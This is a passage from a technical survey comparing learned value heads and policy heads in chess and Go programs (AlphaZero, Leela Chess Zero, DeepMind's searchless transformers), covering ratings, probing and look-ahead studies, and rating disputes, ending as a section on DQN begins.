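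The tournament had 11 players, and each pair played 400 games, for a total of 22,000. The games started from standard openings in a chess encyclopaedia, because players that always pick their top move would otherwise repeat the same games. Ruoss and colleagues calculated the ratings with BayesElo, which estimates all the players' strengths together from all the results. This fixes only the differences between players, so they set the level of the scale by matching their own largest network's rating to the one it had earned against other programs on the chess site Lichess. A rating of 1992 here therefore doesn't mean that the value head would play as well as a human rated 1992.

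Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs in the table are hard to compare because they were trained in different ways and only some of them receive the history of the game. These problems matter much less within the three AlphaZero rows, where every player uses the same network and inputs. The small search is a more serious limitation. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and had a minute per move, whereas 400 simulations add at most a few hundred positions to the tree. The 478 points are probably well below what a full search adds.

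The Elo gap between the raw policy and the program with search is about three times as large in Go as in chess, but this does not show that search matters three times as much in Go. The Go program had five seconds per move, enough for roughly 20,000 simulations at the speed of its training games. Strong chess players also draw many of their games, which, as Silver and colleagues note, compresses the Elo scale.

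### When AlphaZero learns to evaluate

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied how the network's assessment of positions develops over a million training steps. They saved copies of the network during training and fitted probes, small models that estimate a quantity from a frozen network's internal activations. Some quantities, such as material (the worth of the pieces on the board), mobility, king safety and threats, came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. The researchers also defined 116 more specific ones themselves, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They tested every probe on positions from human games that had not been used to fit it. A score of 1 means the probe recovers the quantity perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

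They also predicted the value head's output at successive points in training, from differences in the number of each kind of piece and from Stockfish's broader concepts. Early on, the output depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility became important relatively late. TD-Gammon's network developed similarly, first summing fixed values for checkers and only later taking context into account.

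The probes could hardly recover Stockfish's total score in the first 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, probes in the middle of the network scored above 0.75, and their results levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Probe scores for many other concepts began to rise at about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through the run, and a second run gave very similar results. The policy head's choice of opening moves changed rapidly during the same period, so the timing does not clearly show that the network learned to evaluate before it learned to choose moves.

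The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to look at least one move ahead. A one-ply player using this value head may therefore take some account of the opponent's reply.

This ability matters most in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Stockfish searches until the captures are over before it applies its evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to account for a queen that the opponent is about to take. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. McGrath and colleagues saw this difference in the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish. In 12 of these positions the probe was more favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. One-ply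 play also stops after a single move, even if captures are pending, so an evaluator trained for AlphaZero's kind of search suits it better than Stockfish's would.

A probe shows only that the information is present in a form a simple model can extract. It may be detecting something that usually accompanies king safety, and it can't show that the value head uses what it detects. The fit to the value head's output is more direct evidence of what the value head uses, but it is still a correlation.

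### Training on games played with search

AlphaZero's value head learned entirely from games in which both players searched. McGrath and colleagues used 800 simulations per move throughout their runs. The rating of 1992 therefore shows how well an evaluator trained with search can play, not how good one could become without it.

Search affects the value head's training in several ways. A state's value depends on how play continues, and in self-play training it continues with search. If a position is winning only because of a long combination, a searching player will often find the combination, and the value head learns to rate the position highly. In one-ply self-play, the same position might often end in a loss. Search also changes which positions come up, since stronger players reach different ones. Because the policy and value heads share most of their layers, the value head can also use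 features that developed as the policy head learned to imitate the search.

Even when the network's weights are still random, the search has information that the network lacks, because some simulations near the end of a game reach a finished position, where the rules determine the winner. The search can then favour moves that lead to real wins, and the value head learns from the results. As the network improves, the search improves too and produces better games for the next round of training. The Go ratings suggest how much this loop can add. AlphaGo's raw policy, trained to imitate people, rated 1,517, while AlphaGo Zero's, trained to imitate a search, rated 3,055 on a scale with shared reference points. However, AlphaGo Zero's network was also much deeper, so not all of the gain came from the search.

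Training on searched games may also make the value head worse for one-ply play, because it may give a high score to a position that a searching player would win but a one-ply player would not. Ruoss and colleagues point out that chess programmers also tend to keep their evaluators fast so that a search can call them often, and a slower network might judge positions better. Help from the search probably outweighs both effects, but nobody can tell from the published ratings. One could test this directly by training the same network on games played one-ply and comparing the two value heads without search.

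TD-Gammon 1.0 is closer to such a test, because its network learned only from one-ply games. The value network in the 2016 paper on AlphaGo also learned from games played without tree search, but its inputs included the outcomes of ladders, which are long forced sequences of captures. A small program worked out these outcomes in advance. The paper gives no one-ply rating for the network. Before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind trained a new value network on fast games that the full program had played against itself.

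## Leela Chess Zero: the value head against the policy head

Leela Chess Zero has the same two heads as AlphaZero, and its developers publish the networks, so outside researchers can rate one network's policy and value heads separately and examine its internal computation. In every Leela network they have compared this way, one-ply play with the value head beats playing the policy head's top move. As with AlphaZero, the comparison somewhat favours the value head, because it is applied to the position after each move.

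Leela's developers train the two heads much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero's, but Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which combine into an expected score:

v = P(win) + ½ P(draw)

A position with a 50% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a draw has v = 0.65.

### Ratings and costs

Ruoss and colleagues rated both heads of a Leela network called T82 in the tournament that included AlphaZero. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did the same for two larger networks, Leela-CNN and Leela-CF. Leela-CNN is an older convolutional network with 195 million parameters, while Leela-CF has 191 million and uses their new Chessformer design. They kept the earlier tournament's format and used the rating of one of its players to fix the rating scale.

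| Network | Policy head | Value head, one-ply | Lead of the value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Leela-CNN | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |
| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

These leads correspond to expected scores of 67%, 60% and 63% for the value head against the policy head. Monroe and colleagues give each rating a margin of 36 to 40 points. If the errors are independent, the lead is 72 ± 54 points for Leela-CNN and 92 ± 52 for Leela-CF, so the value head is probably stronger in both networks, but by an uncertain amount. AlphaZero's value head led by 215 points. Leela-CNN has both the weakest policy in the table and the smallest lead, so these results do not suggest that a stronger policy leaves the value head less to add.

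The value head's advantage is more consistent on the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues collected. Leela-CF's policy head fails on 6.5% of them and its value head on 2.8%. The figures are 17.9% and 7.5% for Leela-CNN, and 44% and 18% for AlphaZero. In all three networks, one-ply value play fails on a little under 60% fewer puzzles than the policy head.

The extra strength takes much more computation, because one-ply play runs the network once for every legal move. Monroe and colleagues multiply the computation by 20, which they consider a conservative estimate of the number of legal moves. By that count, Leela-CF needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move with its policy head and 152 billion with its value head. With 30 legal moves, the second figure would be 228 billion. A better network is a much more efficient way to gain strength. Leela-CF's policy head is rated 206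 points above Leela-CNN's value head and uses about a thirtieth of the computation.

Search also makes better use of extra computation, at least in larger amounts. With a search of 400 simulations, T82 was rated 2858, 440 points above its value head. Going from the policy head's single network run to the value head's 20 or 30 adds 126 points, or under 30 per doubling of computation. Going from there to a 400-simulation search adds more than 100 points per doubling. Ruoss and colleagues did not rate a search with only 20 or 30 simulations, so it is unclear whether one-ply play is the best use of that much computation.

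Published descriptions disagree about whether T82 is a convolutional network or a transformer. A convolutional network combines each square with its neighbours, so information about a distant bishop can take several layers to arrive. A transformer's attention heads can pass information directly between any two of the 64 squares. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes T82-768x15x24h as a transformer, and the network's name gives its 768 numbers per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) also calls it a transformer, but gives its size as about 109 million parameters, compared with about 95 million in the 2025 paper.

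T82 is therefore a transformer, if Ruoss and colleagues mean the same network as the other two groups. The ratings suggest they do. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament that included both their network's policy head and the Leela policy that Ruoss and colleagues had rated. The two were rated 2268 and 2292, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

### Solutions that the last layers override

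T82's policy head normally takes the output of the last layer as its input. Sandmann and colleagues removed the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and applied the policy head to the result. This technique, the logit lens, produces a ranking of the moves at each depth of the network. They then played the rankings against each other as if they were separate programs. The ranking taken before the first layer was rated 351, the one after six layers 993 and the one after twelve 1117. The last three layers raised the rating to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268.

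In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, White can force checkmate on the back rank by sacrificing the queen on c8. After thirteen of the fifteen layers, the policy head gives this move a probability of 61.5%. In the final output, the sacrifice has 28.7%, and a losing queen capture on a7 has 63.7%.

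The puzzles used to study such cases come from a database of about 900,000 on the chess site Lichess, filtered to keep those at least three moves long whose first move a much weaker network assigned a low probability. This left 8,648 overridden puzzles and 23,601 that T82 solves. In the overridden set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases T82 plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

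Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they calculated which change in the network's activations would make the policy put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction near the end of the network. The share of the 10,000 general puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same adjustment recovered 71.7% of the overridden set, which had not been used to choose it. Pushing in random directions helped far less. This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures, though Sandmann and colleagues can't say how the network implements that preference.

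The final layer still adds about 600 rating points overall. In the set of solved puzzles, the layer before it ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time, so the final layer corrects about 5,500 puzzles. In the overridden set, it replaces the right move with a wrong one in about 3,800. The preference for safety probably suits most positions in ordinary games but fails when the winning move looks reckless.

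### The value head before and after the move

In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the policy head chose. The two heads may disagree because the value head is evaluating positions one move later than the one the policy head was given. Sandmann and colleagues therefore also recorded the value head's output at the puzzle position, before either move.

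| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

At the puzzle position, the value head doesn't detect the win either. It rates a draw as most likely and a loss as more likely than a win. In the queen-sacrifice example, it gives White a 12.3% chance of winning before the move and 100.0% after it. After any other legal move, White's chance is at most 0.3%. A one-ply player would therefore find the sacrifice easily, because the rules supply the new position and the network can start its calculation again from there, one move closer to checkmate.

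The value head's estimates before the move are also consistent with the policy head's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value head's estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. For the overridden puzzles, this gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy head assigns the correct move a probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is about 76%, so this move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points. The two estimates match only on average over thousands of positions. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, the weighted average is nearly 29%, more than twice the value head's direct estimate.

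An accurate value head should have given these positions a much higher chance of winning, because it is trained on games in which both players search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If the value head's estimates after the correct move are right, a player who chose moves in those proportions would win at least about 70% of the time. So the value head underrates the same positions that the policy head misjudges, which is not surprising because the two heads share all 15 layers.

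Search finds the solution because it reaches the position after the correct move, which the value head rates highly. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the overridden puzzles. In most of the 49 exceptions, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing, and the search stopped exploring that move.

### How the choice of puzzles affects the result

The overridden puzzles are all positions in which the policy head fails, so it scores zero on them by construction. Almost any other competent evaluator would look better on such a sample. If two evaluators are each right in 90% of positions and make their mistakes independently, the second is right in 90% of the positions where the first is wrong, even though the two are equally good. A fair comparison would also need the positions in which the policy head is right and the value head is wrong, which Sandmann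 and colleagues did not collect.

Another condition favours the value head. Sandmann and colleagues kept an overridden puzzle only if the policy head gives each of the player's moves after the correct first one a probability above 50%, to make sure that the network understands the winning line. But this also removes puzzles in which the win is still hard to recognise after the first move, which the value head would be most likely to misjudge.

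The 97.0% also comes from comparing only two moves. A one-ply player has to rank the correct move above every other legal move, so if it chooses by the chance of winning, it would find the first move in at most 97.0% of these puzzles. One-ply play could still do better than a small search. With a limit of 32 positions, which takes about as much computation as one-ply play, Leela's search plays the correct move in 78.3% of the overridden puzzles. It needs a limit of 800 positions to reach 97.8%. The search starts with the moves the policy head rates highest, which are wrong in these puzzles, whereas a one-ply player evaluates every legal move to the same depth.

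The value head's advantage is smaller on the general puzzle set, which was not selected for the policy head's failures. Leela-CF's policy head fails 650 of these puzzles and its value head fails 280, so the value head solves at least 57% of the puzzles that the policy head misses. In complete games, the advantage shrinks to the 92 rating points in the table. Most moves in a game are not tactical puzzles, and the policy head handles them well enough.

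### Look-ahead inside a forward pass

The main evidence that a chess network performs learned look-ahead comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024). Jenner and colleagues studied T82's policy head on puzzles that it solves but a much weaker network misses. They looked for traces of the third move in the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

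In one experiment, researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for a single square from the changed board into the run on the original. If the network uses the information stored at that square, the correct move should become less likely. Copying the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In another experiment, they found an attention head in one of the last layers that carries information from this square back to the square where the first move lands. They also trained probes that could read the third move from the network's activations.

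Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the overridden puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed there. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. Their probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The attention head has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Deleting the entry that links the third move to the first reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least about 4.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, deleting that entry had a larger effect than deleting the other 4,095 together.

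Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers more than one line, though the effects varied widely between positions. Cruz also identified other attention heads that seem to be involved in look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues tested four of these on the overridden puzzles, two behaved like the original head and two had no visible effect.

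These experiments show that information about a later move affects the choice of the first one. Critics doubt that this amounts to search. A search generates alternatives, evaluates where each one leads and compares the results, whereas most of the tests follow a single winning line. A network could also learn a common combination as one pattern that includes the later moves. Some critics argue that if Leela had learned a general search procedure, it should need fewer stored patterns, and there is no sign that it does. Defenders reply that a network can rely mostly on patterns and still calculate some moves ahead, and that there is no sharp line between the two.

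In puzzles not filtered with the weaker network, T82 might often pick the right first move merely because it looks natural. The filter leaves only unusually deceptive positions, so the sample can show that look-ahead exists, but not how much of the policy's rating of 2292 depends on it.

Sandmann and colleagues come closest to measuring how often the network needs look-ahead. They took 2,068 overridden puzzles in which the copying test detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. When they deleted the single attention entry, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they deleted all the head's other entries. Also deleting the matching entry in a second head raised the first figure to 44.4%. In the remaining puzzles, the information may take other routes through the network, or the network may have found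 the move without it.

All of these tests measure the probability of a move, so they concern the policy head. The value head takes input from the same layers and could use the same information. It gives a much higher chance of winning in the puzzles that the policy head solves than in those it fails. This could be because both heads depend on the same look-ahead, or because the solved puzzles are easier. The ratings in the table therefore don't show how much calculation takes place inside the network.

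### Improving the policy with the value head and no search

The value head can also help the policy head without choosing any moves itself. Miłosz and colleagues took a released Leela network, which matches Leela-CF in all its published dimensions, and continued its training through self-play with no tree search at all. The policy head chose each move, and the value head graded it by how much the player's expected score changed:

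A(s,a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v(s) is the player's expected score before the move, and v(s′) is the opponent's expected score after it. If the player's score is 0.40 before a move and the opponent's is 0.45 afterwards, the player's score has risen to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The advantage is 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15, so training makes the move more likely. This advantage is the TD error with no discount and no reward until the game ends, so the value head serves as a critic. The value head also continues to learn by TD learning. A slowly changing copy of the network supplies v(s′), which keeps the target from shifting too quickly.

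Without a safeguard, this process reinforces the moves to which the policy already assigns high probability. In a version that had none, the policy put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows when the policy assigns little probability to moves the original network rated highly.

After 2,000 updates, each based on one move from 1,024 parallel games, the best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points stronger than the original. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Its accuracy on a new set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.7%, and it solved 81% of forced checkmates in four moves, up from 77%. The gain in strength is small, and some of it is probably luck because this was the best of many versions.

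The value head's one-ply play is rated 92 points above the policy head in Monroe and colleagues' tournament, so the new training closed less than a fifth of that gap. This may be partly because the training was so short. A policy also learns only about the moves it tries. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions, and in 71% of these it ranked the correct move second. Training corrected many of these near misses, but none of the 390 positions in which the original network had given the correct move a probability below 5%. A one-ply value player doesn't have this problem, because it scores every legal move, however low its probability under the policy.

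Miłosz and colleagues examined six of the corrected positions in detail. In five of them, the original value head already rated the position after the winning move clearly better than the one after the move the policy had preferred. So as soon as self-play tried the winning move, the advantage was positive and training could reinforce it. The policy can thus learn to choose, in one network run, some of the moves that previously required evaluating the next position separately.

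A copy of the network trained directly on puzzle solutions, without self-play, solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, far more than any self-play version, but its rating fell by 258 points. Success on puzzles is thus a poor guide to strength in complete games, which is another reason not to read too much into the value head's large lead on puzzles.

The fine-tuning used no search, but the network it started from had learned both its policy and its values from games played with search. The experiment shows that an evaluator can improve an already strong policy by scoring one move at a time, but not whether the same method could have produced a policy of that strength from random weights.

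## DeepMind's chess transformers trained to predict win chances

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess evaluators for a player that never searches, unlike the value heads of AlphaZero and Leela, which were trained to work inside a search. They revised the paper in October 2024 and renamed it *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. In the revised version's tournament, their largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2299, above AlphaZero's value head (1992) and below Leela's (2418). It reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

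### Labels from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, played mostly by people of widely varying strength, and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then searched each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds and scored it in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). This produced 15.3 billion scored position-move pairs, which they released as part of a benchmark called ChessBench. The scoring would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

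They converted each score to a win chance with a formula that Lichess uses:

win chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn gives a 59% chance of winning, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 98%. DeepMind then divided the 0–100% range into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained the network to predict the right bin. The network reads the position as 77 characters of a standard text notation, followed by one token for the move, and outputs a probability for every bin. Its estimate for the move is the average of the bins weighted by these probabilities, so it can distinguish two moves whose win chances differ by less than a bin's width. The number of bins matters little, as a small network solved 83.0% of puzzles with 16 bins and 83.8% with 128.

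The finished player doesn't search, but it learned only from labels produced by search. "Amortized" in the later title means that the developers run the searches once, during labelling, and the network then approximates the results with little compute. TD-Gammon 1.0 is therefore still better evidence that an evaluator can become strong without search at any stage. Longer searches didn't consistently make the labels more useful, at least for a small network. Puzzle scores stayed between 83.3% and 85.4% as Stockfish's time per move rose from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds.

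### Three kinds of player

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three different targets, each with its own rule for choosing a move. An action-value network predicts the win chance after a given move, and the player

chooses the a that maximises Q̂(s,a) = Σ z P(z|s,a)

where z runs over the win chances that the bins stand for. A state-value network predicts the win chance of the player to move. Its player is greedy at one ply and

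chooses the a that minimises V̂(s′) = Σ z P(z|s′)

The third network imitates Stockfish. It learns which move Stockfish scored highest, a method called behavioural cloning, and the player

chooses the a that maximises P(a|s)

All three networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy, −log P(correct label). The main networks, including the one with 270 million parameters, predict action values.

The action-value player still needs a list of legal moves. Stockfish gives no score for an illegal move, so the network is never trained to rate one. If the network could choose from all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, its top-rated move would be legal in at most about a tenth of positions. The imitating network picks a legal move more than 99% of the time, because every move it was trained to predict was legal.

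### Strength and scale

| Parameters | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2007 | 85.5% | 64.2% |
| 136 million | 2224 | 92.1% | 68.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 93.5% | 69.4% |

These figures are from the first version of the paper. In the final version, the largest network solves 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, though Monroe and colleagues measured its score at 94.2%. Only about 1% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

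Playing strength had not levelled off as the networks grew. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added about 55 rating points per doubling, and the final doubling added 75. More data helped at every size. Networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on positions from only 10,000 games, but not with 100,000 games. With the same 50 milliseconds per legal move that it had for labelling, Stockfish still rated about 400 points above the largest network. But it took 1.5 seconds per move on average, compared with 57 milliseconds for the network.

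The network ranks moves much less well than it plays. Kendall's τ between its ranking and Stockfish's is only 0.30, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the network puts about 65% of pairs of moves in the same order as Stockfish. A greedy player can still play well with such a ranking because it always plays the top-ranked move, so the order of two bad moves doesn't matter.

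Depth seems to matter as well as size. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. The share of puzzles solved rose from 62.3% with two layers to 76.2% with four and 81.3% with eight, then dipped to 80.4% with sixteen. They had reasoned that a deeper network could carry out more steps of a search-like calculation in one forward pass. The results are compatible with learned look-ahead, but extra layers also help with many tasks that don't involve it.

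The smallest network did much worse at Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled order. Its blitz rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the evaluator clearly depends on positions resembling those in its training data.

### Evaluating against imitating

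To compare prediction targets, Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks of 9 million parameters on positions from the same million games. The action-value player won easily, but its network had learned from about 1.6 billion labels, while the other two had learned from about 55 million each. This is because a position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 action values but only one state value or best move. In an appendix, they trained all three again on 40 million labels each.

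| Target | Puzzles solved, same games | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (imitation) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When the players are trained on equal numbers of labels, the action-value player no longer leads the state-value player, and its lead over the imitator falls by about half. Both still lead the imitator by about 250 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 81% against it.

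Ruoss and colleagues think the remaining gap comes from how much information each label contains. A label that gives only the best move doesn't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost the queen. They suspect that an imitator trained on Stockfish's whole distribution over the moves would largely catch up. Leela's results offer some support, since its policy heads learn from the search's whole distribution and trail their value heads by only 72 to 126 points. The comparison is imperfect because Leela's two heads share a network and DeepMind's three players do not.

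Whether 40 million labels each is a fair comparison depends on whether engine time is limited. Stockfish found the best move by scoring every legal move separately, so one label for the imitator took as much engine time as about 30 action values. For a developer with a fixed budget of engine time, the relevant result is the first comparison between the imitator and the action-value evaluator, which the evaluator leads by 492 points. Some of the evaluators' advantage may also come from the extra computation they use during play, as with AlphaZero and Leela.

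The state-value player gets the exact next position from the rules of chess, but this gave it no measurable advantage over the action-value player, which suggests that a network can easily learn the effect of a single chess move. However, a difference in training may hide some of the benefit. The state-value network trained on positions that people had reached in games, but during play it has to score the position after every legal move, including absurd ones, which were part of the action-value network's training data.

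Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, repeated the comparison with networks of about 7 million parameters and much less data. With 100,000 games, the imitator was rated 1467 and the state-value player 1078, although both learned from 6.6 million records. The action-value player reached 1521, but it learned from about 30 times as many records. With 10,000 games, the imitator was rated 1075 and the state-value player 1028. The state-value player gained only 50 points from ten times the data, which suggests that something went wrong in its training, but evaluators evidently don't beat imitators under all conditions.

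Ye and colleagues' own network supports the idea that the content of the labels matters most. It learns to predict Stockfish's best move together with the next few positions and the best moves in them. During play, it starts with these blank and fills them in over 20 passes. Trained on the same 100,000 games, it was rated 1995, far above the action-value player, though it never learned a value. In smaller runs, predicting the later positions and moves raised its agreement with Stockfish's best move from 22.1% to 41.3%. Agreement was still 39.5% when the later moves in the training data were random but the positions correctly followed from them. It was 22.7% when the positions were random too. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from learning what moves do to the board rather than from seeing good continuations.

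Later Leela networks also complicate the case for evaluation. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) played a 243-million-parameter Leela network against DeepMind's largest in 1,000-game matches. The Leela network's policy head, which imitates Leela's search, was 48 points stronger with about a thirtieth of the computation. The policy head of Leela-CF, the Chessformer network from 2026, leads DeepMind's evaluator by 75 points with less than a fiftieth of the computation, and its value head leads by 167 with about a third. The Leela networks had much more data and a design suited to the chessboard, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training target, but they show that the choice between evaluating and imitating can matter less than the data and the network.

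### Won positions and repetitions

DeepMind's player chooses every move from scratch and keeps no plan between moves, which causes trouble in winning positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues put all these cases in the top bin. The win-chance formula also puts an advantage of about 13 pawns in that bin. Several moves may then have almost the same predicted value, so tiny prediction errors determine which one the player chooses.

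In one game against a person, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6. It instead played a knight check on d6, which forces mate in five. The network isn't bound to continue that mate on its next move, so it can keep switching from one winning line to another. The longer this goes on, the more chances it has to blunder or let the game end in a draw.

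A more accurate evaluator of the same kind would not solve the problem. If every won position is worth exactly 1, all moves that keep the win look equally good, so a player with perfect values can move from one won position to another forever. The evaluator needs to assign higher values to faster wins. For example, if a win lost 1% of its value for each move it took, mate in three would be worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951, which fall in different bins. Singh and Yee's bound on greedy play assumes a discount of this sort, so it rules out endless delay by a player with perfect values.

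Ruoss and colleagues used a patch instead. If the network gives its five best moves a win chance above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, Stockfish chooses among the five. The patch can't help in a bad position, because it applies only when both programs rate the position as winning. But a search engine did help to finish some of the games, and without that help the network would probably have drawn some of the games it won.

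Draws by repetition needed another patch. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the text notation doesn't record earlier positions, so the network can't distinguish a harmless move from one that throws away a win by repeating. Before each turn, the surrounding program checks whether any move would complete a threefold repetition and sets the win chance of such a move to 50%. Because the check covers only the move that completes the repetition, the player may still reach a position where the opponent can force one. A search with access to the game history could detect this in advance.

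The lack of look-ahead also shows in ordinary positions. In one game that chess masters analysed, the network gave up a rook for a knight on b4 because it evaluated the position as better for Black. Stockfish's evaluation differed, and the masters agreed with Stockfish. One move later, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's too. A search of even a few plies would have given the network this better evaluation before it chose its move.

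### Disputes over "grandmaster-level" and "without search"

Both halves of the original title drew objections. Ye and colleagues class the action-value and state-value players as depth-one search, and Monroe and Chalmers describe choosing by value as emulating such a search. Ruoss and colleagues concede that the state-value player may count as a one-step search, because it needs the rules to produce the next positions, and they claim "without search" only for the action-value player and the imitator. If search means exploring sequences of moves, none of the three players searches. But the critics are right that the two value-based players consider each option separately, which an ordinary policy network does not.

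The dispute over calling the network "grandmaster" level is mostly about rating pools, the groups of opponents against which ratings are measured. To become a grandmaster, a player has to reach a rating of 2500 with FIDE, the international chess federation, in games that usually last hours. The network's rating of 2895 comes from playing people in 174 blitz games, which give each side only a few minutes. In 228 other games, nearly all against programs, its rating was 2299.

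Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost games, whereas many programs play on and benefit from the network's indecision in winning positions. People and programs also seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably. The masters who studied its games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single blunder decided the game. They described its style as aggressive and optimistic, which works better against people.

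*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the conversion from Lichess to FIDE ratings. It guesses that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher for the same skill, and that the gap is wider at the top. Magnus Carlsen's best Lichess rating, for example, is 500 points above his best FIDE rating. If so, a Lichess rating of 2895 would be barely grandmaster strength, and 2299 might correspond to about 2000 FIDE. The post also notes that Lichess doesn't automatically pair people with programs, so anyone who played the network had to seek it out. Those opponents may not resemble ordinary players with the same rating.

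Members of the DeepMind team replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people, who ranged from beginners to grandmasters. They added that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. The post's author accepted this and added a note that the program was as good as described. Another commenter, a regular Lichess player, thought a 2900 rating clearly indicated grandmaster strength, since most grandmasters there have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800.

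The 6–0 result is the most useful of these facts. If the two players were equally strong and no games were drawn, the network would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six, so it was probably stronger than that grandmaster at blitz. But the match is unpublished and involved only one opponent. The record of 2 losses in 365 games is harder to interpret without knowing how many opponents were strong.

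These results don't show how the network would perform in slow games. As one commenter on the post noted, a player that doesn't search gains nothing from extra thinking time, while a human opponent can use it to calculate. Blitz therefore favours the network, especially as its main weakness is tactical. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason and because the ratings depend so heavily on the pool. They think a claim of grandmaster strength would have to be settled at classical time controls, and they note that no one has tested these networks under those conditions.

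The final abstract by Ruoss and colleagues still calls a rating of 2895 "grandmaster level", although the title no longer includes the phrase. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the term to the policy head of a Leela network called BT4 and reports a 5–0 record against one person rated above 2100. That record is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. Ignoring draws, a player rated 400 points above the opponent would win all five games about 62% of the time, and a player only 200 points above would do so about 25% of the time.

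## Action-value networks that choose actions directly, in Atari games and robots

DeepMind's action-value chess player had no transition model, but the surrounding program still gave it a list of legal moves and ran the network once for each. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind published in 2015 for Atari video games, needs only one run to choose an action. It reads the last four screen images and outputs a value for every joystick action. The program then plays the action with the highest value, without predicting the next screen.

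### Learning action values from play

DQN learns by Q-learning, a form of TD learning from 1989. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes its estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max over b of Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

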